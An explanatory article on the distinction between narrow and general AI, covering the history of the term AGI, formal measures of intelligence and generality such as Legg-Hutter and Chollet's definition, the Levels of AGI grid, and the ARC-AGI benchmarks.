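# General and Narrow Artificial Intelligence, and Whether Everyday Human Competence Is a Needed Target

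## Where the distinction between narrow and general AI comes from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly classify systems as narrow or general. A narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability at roughly human level or above, though definitions differ on how broad that ability must be and which human abilities count. For decades every system that worked well was plainly narrow, so the distinction was easy to apply. It is harder to apply now because some systems handle a very wide range of requests and do better than most people at many of them, but still fail at things an ordinary adult does without thinking.

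In this field, a task is any piece of work whose result somebody can judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. Most current systems get their skills from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to score better on a measure called the training objective. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a system that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, whereas a plain chatbot returns a single reply. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

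Harnesses make it harder to say how intelligent a given model is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model then counts as more intelligent inside a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

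### An aim the field set aside

The founders of AI wanted the general kind. John McCarthy's introduction to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, held at the start of the field, included the goal of getting a computer to use human language. A passage quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooksibentifies not knowing how to write the programs as a bigger obstacle than slow machines. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky, who had signed the same proposal, predicting in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Most of that list is everyday competence, meaning what nearly every healthy adult can do without special training.

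The early programs came nowhere near general intelligence. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1963, split a goal, such as finishing a puzzle, into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and sums in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel objected that these are not really general problems, because the program did no learning. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, tackled common sense directly by having a large staff type in everyday knowledge as statements of formal logic. Pennachin and Goertzel say it produced a useful database but drifted away from general intelligence.

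After disappointments like these, most researchers turned to problems they could finish. In their *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel write that mainstream researchers grew wary of grand projects and worked instead on domain-specific problems and single mental functions. Defenders of the change say it made the field more rigorous, because researchers now had to support their claims with theorems or experiments. Wang and Goertzel accept that it brought practical gains, but complain that the field had become too fragmented for anyone to combine its results into a general system. As advocates of the rival approach, they could be expected to make this complaint, but no general system existed in 2012 to refute it.

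### Two coinages

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that countries with self-replicating factories, or with machines able to run all of war production, could rearm so fast that their rivals would feel pressure to strike first. He used the term for machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any phase of industry or war that would otherwise require a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

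Gubrud judged such systems by the jobs they could do. He wrote that they need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any competence that their application does not strictly require. He also expected them to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence. A machine that could not make small talk and had no sense of humour could therefore qualify, provided its industrial or military work required neither.

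The phrase spread through other people, who coined it separately. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

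Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg himself, date his suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007. Goertzel remembered the suggestion as "2002 or so" and the book as 2005, but the bibliography of his 2012 chapter with Wang also lists the book under 2007, so 2007 looks right.

The book's idea of AGI was closer to an autonomous, learning mind than to the replacement for human labour that Gubrud had described. Pennachin and Goertzel defined narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. An AGI would solve various complex problems in various domains and would also control itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Another definition from the book, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, adds that the system must learn to solve problems it did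 not know about when it was built. A machine could meet Gubrud's description but not the book's, or the reverse, and some later arguments over whether a system "is AGI" go back to this difference.

Goertzel had doubts about all three words in "artificial general intelligence". He questioned "general" because, he wrote, no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system is better at some kinds of problem than others. He kept the term partly because it echoes the *g* factor, or general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among people's scores on different mental tests.

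Few people took up the name. In the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told the journalist George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) counts around 40 researchers at a first workshop in 2006. They started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because the mainstream did not share their outlook. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on specific problems.

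The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term was a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Some outsiders disliked the term, including Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and called it "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on games, when some of the game-playing research later helped advance machine intelligence. Her historical point is strong, and it makes "narrow" a poor word for judging research programmes, though it can still be a good word for describing a finished machine.

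### Strong AI and superintelligence

Two older expressions are often used in place of "AGI", though each means something different. One is "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for roughly what Goertzel came to call AGI. Kurzweil paired it with "narrow AI", a term Goertzel (2007) believed he himself had picked up from Kurzweil. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong AI" because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting label for a chess player as strong as Deep Blue, and because philosophers had already given "strong AI" another meaning.

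That meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. He argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by their shapes and pass symbols back out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would understand no more than the man does.

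Searle's argument is disputed (one reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese), but it assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so it is not an objection to AGI defined by ability. A machine could do every job on Gubrud's list without understanding anything. Strong AI could also be narrow. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man and a burnt hamburger in a restaurant. If that program had truly understood its stories, it would have been strong AI in Searle's sense, but it still could have done very little. The 2007 book blurred the distinction between AGI and strong AI by referring to "worries" and "feelings", which is one reason to prefer a definition of AGI by ability alone.

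Superintelligence differs from AGI in how well the machine performs. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AGI requires only roughly human-level performance. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason why humans should be the summit. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". But many people have since merged the two terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that people who say AGI now often mean superintelligence, or else something about souls or consciousness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the US Marine Corps University website, treats the terms as synonyms, referring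 to "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence", and also calls AGI strong AI. If AGI must beat the best humans at practically everything, a single weakness disqualifies a machine, and no human would meet the standard either.

### Why language models unsettle the contrast

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person, but it does nothing else. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) calls Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a classic narrow system because it could not readily apply its skill to other problems without substantial human reprogramming. The paper says much the same of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To adapt Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram it and score new data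 by hand, which the paper compares to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task. Each of these machines could do only the job it was built for, so one could tell how narrow it was from its intended purpose.

That inference fails for an LLM. Its basic training objective, predicting the next word of a passage, is about as specific as a chess engine's, but passages of text concern everything people write about. A model that can add will better predict the last line of a worked sum, and one that has learned some geography will better predict the end of a sentence about rivers. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's article, that next-word prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that the set of things a user can ask for therefore "becomes open-ended". On these grounds, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in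 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Musser more cautiously, and perhaps more usefully, describes the calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first LLMs as general but barely articulate.

One objection from neurology is that language is a separate faculty in humans, so skill with it need not come with other abilities. People who lose their speech through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. That may be true, but it explains only how one objective could produce many abilities. Researchers still have to test each model to find out how good those abilities are.

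Joscha Bach and Goertzel, two of the AGI pioneers, remain unconvinced for other reasons. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet; it should read far less than people do and learn better from it. Goertzel had been using Astra, the OpenAI model whose release in September 2026 came with talk that AGI had arrived or was close. He found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a system acquires its abilities, not the range of those abilities. Goertzel's observation about speed is a stronger argument against superintelligence than against AGI, since a human-level machine need not do anything that a capable human cannot.

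LLMs also fit badly with what the AGI community expected. Wang and Goertzel reported in 2012 that most of its members believed a general system could not be built by combining specialized ones, and that an AGI project should often start from a blueprint of the whole mind. LLMs came out of mainstream machine learning without such a blueprint. Wang now complains that many people treat "AGI" and "LLM" as the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives.

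Wang distinguishes four meanings of the "G" in AGI. Critics sometimes take it to mean solving every problem, which no AGI researcher has proposed. A common reading is solving every problem that humans can solve. Some theorists aim to solve every computable problem, using a formal model that no computer can run. Wang's own goal is a system that can at least try to solve any problem it can represent.

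Only one of those readings mentions people, so whether human ability is the right measure is a separate question. In Alan Turing's test, a program tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that passing would be sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. They remarked that humans would fail the reverse test, because we cannot imitate even a pocket calculator without unreasonably long delays.

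Researchers differ on how much it matters if a system lacks some abilities that ordinary adults have. Adams and colleagues criticized Deep Blue and Watson for lacking the common sense of a five-year-old, whereas Gubrud would have asked whether the job required it. Mitchell told Scientific American that when machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That excludes greasing a car, which Minsky had expected his machine to do. It is unclear whether dropping physical tasks corrected a bias toward human bodies or just made the standard easier to meet.

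## Breadth of ability and level of ability

A system's level is how well it performs a given task, and its breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated level. The reference class is the weighted set of tasks used to judge breadth. "General" always refers to some set of tasks, even if nobody writes it down, so dropping physical tasks from the definition of AGI changed the standard without changing any system. For example, removing car repair from the reference class makes a chatbot look broader but leaves its level at every other task unchanged.

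A system's level and breadth of ability can vary independently. A chess engine plays far better than any person but does nothing else. A simple phone assistant might set alarms, convert units and read out the weather, but do none of these better than its owner could.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose researchers test two systems on ten families of tasks. System A scores 90% on three families and 10% on the other seven. System B scores 34% on all ten. Both average 34%.

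With a pass mark of 30%, B passes all ten families and A passes three, so B looks much more general. With a pass mark of 50%, A still passes three but B passes none. B passes more families at any pass mark above 10% and up to 34%, and A passes more at any pass mark above 34% and up to 90%. Which system is more general therefore depends on the pass mark chosen.

Other ways of combining the scores don't settle whether A or B ranks higher either. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) lists three common ones: the average, the worst result and the best result. A and B have the same average, B has the higher worst result (34% against 10%), and A has the higher best result (90% against 34%).

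A sensible pass mark depends on what the system is for. A tool that finds a third of the bugs in a program is useful if a programmer can check its suggestions quickly, but a translator that gets a third of a contract right is useless. The pass mark may therefore have to differ between tasks, in which case any claim about a system's breadth also depends on the mark chosen for each task.

### Averaging over every computable environment

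In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tasks by hand. They distilled many experts' definitions into an informal one, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turned it into a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or problem fits this format.

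The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way;
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
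- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine";
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the sum.

The formula gives simple environments the most weight because each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weights must decrease in some way, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter tie the weight to simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next,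 but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The formula's weighting similarly gives higher scores to agents that, on average, favor simple explanations.

Specialists tend to score low on this measure. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of the reward that followed each action, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. The basic learner would lose every game of chess, but it learns something in a huge number of environments, so its universal intelligence is higher.

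Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires checking that no shorter program gives the same result, but some shorter programs will keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the measure by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a practical test of this kind. The formula is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in an agent's "(hypothetical) Legg-Hutter intelligence score", or in its performance over some other very broad set of tasks.

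Legg and Hutter's measure still involves a choice of tasks, made through the weights it gives to environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The objection is fair because an environment with a short description may be one that no machine will ever meet. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine changes the complexities assigned to environments and can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple reference machines, but had no complete solution.

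The measure also combines level and breadth into one number. $\Upsilon$ is a weighted total, so an agent with a few excellent results can score the same as one with many mediocre results, just as A and B have the same average.

### Success up to a given difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish breadth of ability from level of ability by ordering tasks by difficulty. They consider an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. They define capability separately, as how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets.

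Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. The metric takes four steps:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. $M$ weights each success in proportion to its difficulty. The spread, $S$, measures how far the curve departs from a step function, and generality, $\Gamma$, is $1/S$.

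Suppose three agents are tested on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, $M$ is 12.5, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but $M$ is 25, so the spread is 5 and the generality is 0.2. The third, a stranger case, fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it. Its capability is again 5, but its spread is about 7.1 and its generality is about 0.14, the lowest of the three.

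An agent that reliably does only the very easiest tasks has infinite generality on this metric, so a high score means little without a measure of the agent's capability. The metric's advantage over the general factor from human testing is that it describes one agent rather than a whole population of test-takers.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and programs. How closely capability and generality were related varied from test to test. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs tried to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but missed simple series that followed a different one. Capability and generality were almost unrelated in a maze test with 496 participants (a correlation of 0.03),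 but rose together closely in an object-recognition test (0.92). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the narrow range of difficulties in the object-recognition test might have produced that result.

The weakness in measuring generality is that the result depends on how difficulty is defined. In a test on classifying iris flowers, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 classification programs using two measures of difficulty. When difficulty depended on how many of a flower's nearest neighbours belonged to another species, a kind of decision tree was the most general program. When it depended on how many conditions were needed to classify the flower, a support vector machine came first. If researchers instead rate difficulty by how many people fail a task, a machine whose strengths differ from ours will tend to look less general, because some tasks that are easy for people will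 be hard for it.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Both formulas are too demanding for everyday use. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose a simpler scheme, known as "Levels of AGI", which places systems in a grid by performance and generality. "Narrow" has its usual meaning, and "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

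| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | (none stated) | Calculator software, compilers | Services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
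| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

To earn a rating in the "General" column, a system must reach that level on most of the tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading language models were "Competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only "Emerging" at most others, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Level 1, "Emerging AGI", overall.

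Morris and colleagues have since renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but the current text of the paper keeps the 2023 rating and its date. It applies only to the models of that time, so it can't be used to rate the models of 2026. In a 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, replace the single level with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system with a sample of people on each. Their example profiles are of hypothetical systems.

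The two schemes compare machines with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In the 2023 grid, the comparison group changes with the task and includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. "Competent AGI" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds, because it requires a system to match the median practitioner at accounting, Finnish translation, programming and most other skilled work, which no one person can do.

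The grid is most useful for showing that people who disagree about whether AGI exists may be using different rows. The early definition associated with Legg, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits "Competent AGI". OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, fits "Exceptional AGI" better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had arrived was about "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but objected that a model that can't reliably produce correct code or mathematics doesn't yet perform well enough. As in the dispute over A and B, one side requires a higher level of performance than the other.

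### A calculator, a game-learner and a language model

A calculator's measured generality depends heavily on the reference class of tasks. If the class is arithmetic, and difficulty is the number of digits in a sum, the calculator gets every sum right up to its digit limit and none beyond it. This is a perfect step, so its generality on the 2021 metric is infinite. If the class is all mental work, its generality is very low, because it solves some tasks that people find very hard and fails nearly all the easy ones. It would also score poorly on universal intelligence, because it does not learn from reward. Morris and colleagues' grid lists it at Level 0 because it isn't AI, even though outdoing everyone at long division ought to make it "Superhuman Narrow". Level 0, unlike the other levels, therefore depends on the kind of system rather than on how well it performs.

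AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three. Its ability is broad within board games, and certainly broader than Deep Blue's. It is still listed as "Narrow" in the grid, which is right when the tasks considered include writing letters and planning holidays. Part of this breadth also comes from the training method's ability to acquire new skills, not from skills that a single trained copy has, since a copy trained on chess can't play Go until it has been trained again.

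An LLM's profile is the opposite of a chess engine's. It can attempt nearly anything a user can describe, so it is very broad when the pass mark is low. As the pass mark rises, it fails some kinds of task sooner than others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described the language models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which would make them fairly general but not very capable. By 2023, in Morris and colleagues' rating, the level had risen for essays and simple code but not for most other tasks. A curve showing breadth at every pass mark would describe such a system better than the word "general", and would show improvements that would not appear at a single threshold.

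### Who chooses the tasks?

A sceptic can object that even such a curve depends on how somebody divides and weights the tasks. In the example above, suppose a tester counts the seven families at which A is weak as one family, "common sense". No fact determines whether common sense is one ability or seven. With this grouping, A passes three of the four families at a pass mark of 50%, and its average rises from 34% to 70%, while B's stays at 34%.

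Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a similar case. Two agents have the same average score, 0.625, on six tasks. One scores something on every task, while the other fails two completely, so the first seems more general. But each task consists of four items, and if a tester sorts the 24 items into four subject areas instead, the first agent fails one whole area. They propose ignoring subject areas and comparing the agents by item difficulty, which makes the second agent more general because it reliably solves the easy items. This removes the need to draw boundaries between subjects, but the iris test shows that the choice of difficulty measure can then decide the result.

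In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to the attempt to define general intelligence. If the reference class is what humans do, they argue, it is circular to call success on it general. If the class is everything computable, the goal is not feasible, because no machine with finite resources can be strong across it. The second objection applies to a definition that demands high performance everywhere. It is much weaker against Legg and Hutter's formula, which is a scale on which even the simplest learner has a score, or the 2023 grid, which requires only most of a wide range of tasks. Refusing to weight the tasks does not solve the problem either, because under the conditions of the "no free lunch" theorems, which treat all possible problems evenly, every method does equally well on average.

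The best reply to the sceptic is to accept that breadth is relative to a reference class and to state the class. "General" on its own is vague, but "reaches the median professional's level on 90% of the tasks that office workers do at a computer" can be tested. The purpose of the claim should determine the class. An employer and a biologist may reasonably choose different classes, and they needn't agree on a single ranking of breadth.

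Stating the class doesn't stop a developer from choosing one that makes its product look good. Morris and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. To show that a system falls short of a level, a critic only needs to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Once critics can find only very specialised failures, those failures no longer matter in practice. But Morris and colleagues don't say how many failures are too many. In one place they require success on "most" tasks, and in another they expect "a very high percentage". A system could easily meet the first condition without meeting the second.

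If one system does at least as well as another on every task in the class, no regrouping or reweighting of those tasks can make it score lower. A language model will rank as broader than a chess engine on almost any list that includes much besides chess, but it doesn't meet this condition because the engine is better at chess. A and B are harder to compare because each beats the other on some of the ten families, so a tester can choose weights that make either one win.

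## Having skills and being able to learn new ones

Two systems with the same scores on every task in a reference class can still differ greatly in how well they learn a new one. One may learn it from a few examples, while the other may stay useless at it until its developers retrain it.

In people, skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. As the AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would have been useful for many other things. The inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers wrote its chess knowledge into it.

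### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying data, but that neither makes the system better at learning. For example, an engineer might work out how to solve one type of IQ-test question and write the solution as a program. The program answers such questions perfectly because the engineer has already done the thinking.

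Data can do the same job. For example, a program could use a lookup table that lists game situations with a good response to each. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and copies the response. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game. It can handle situations close to its entries, but adding more entries doesn't improve its ability to generalise. If the game changes, somebody must fill the table again.

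Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like these tables. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can often play well with a new character on the first try. Within days of the program's public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

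Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that recognises new photos of cats and dogs generalises locally, to new cases of a known kind. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly, handling unforeseen situations across a whole domain. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in many domains, and in 2019 he attributed it only to humans and possibly other animals. He thinks a fair test should use situations that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers could solve the problem in advance.

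### Chollet's definition, part by part

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

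where:

- the scope is the reference class of tasks, and $T$ is one of them;
- $\omega_T$ is the value that the tester places on the task, and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it;
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning the whole series of situations, responses and feedback during training, and $p_C$ is its probability (the sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$);
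- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of a successful program that is still missing if one already has the untrained system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training;
- $P$ is priors, the share of a successful program that the untrained system already supplies;
- $E$ is experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale.

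Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.4 units of experience, so its fraction is 0.6/0.6, or 1. The other absorbs information more slowly and needs 1.0 unit, so its fraction is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, even though it ends up with the same skill.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least familiar part of his definition, with a program that must label points on a line. In training, it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would get this right, although it would be longer. Merely finding the simplest rule that fits past data therefore earns no credit under Chollet's definition, whereas Legg and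 Hutter's measure favours agents that prefer simple explanations.

The lookup table scores almost zero. If it was filled from training examples that cover the game densely, the program that did perfectly in training already handles the test, so $GD$ is close to zero. $E$ is also large because the table needed so many examples. If the developer filled in the table beforehand, $GD$ is again close to zero because the untrained system already contains the answers.

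As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $GD$, $P$ and $E$ all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, though Chollet suggests adding them where they matter. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because a system that had already mastered every useful task and could learn nothing more would score zero, yet few people would call it stupid. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he accepts skill alone as the right measure when the user only wants a known task done.

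### Grid puzzles from 2019 to 2025

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the correct result for a new grid, and gets three attempts.

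ARC's design controls most parts of the formula, at least roughly. Its tasks rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think humans are born with: objects persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have insides and outsides. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and a private set of tasks with new rules prevents developers from preparing answers in advance. But Chollet admitted that he had not measured generalisation difficulty or shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

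Progress was slow at first. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best competition score had reached 53.5% by 2024. The main advance that year was test-time training, in which a program trains its model further on a task's examples before answering that task. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, then showed that systems based on language models could also solve unfamiliar puzzles.

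ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the earlier puzzles. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% with a fairly small model, synthetic training puzzles and test-time training.

Not all of these scores reflect broad ability. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that a model with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A program built for grid puzzles can evidently do fairly well at them even if it can do little else.

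Large models may also have benefited from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used ARC's own number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in training. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. With dense enough coverage, the result would be close to Chollet's lookup table, but with kinds of puzzle as its entries.

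### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration and two hidden sets of 55 each. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

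Scores depend on the number of actions, which stands in for experience. If $h$ is the human baseline number of actions for a level and $a$ is the number the machine took, the level score is about $(h/a)^2$, with limited extra credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

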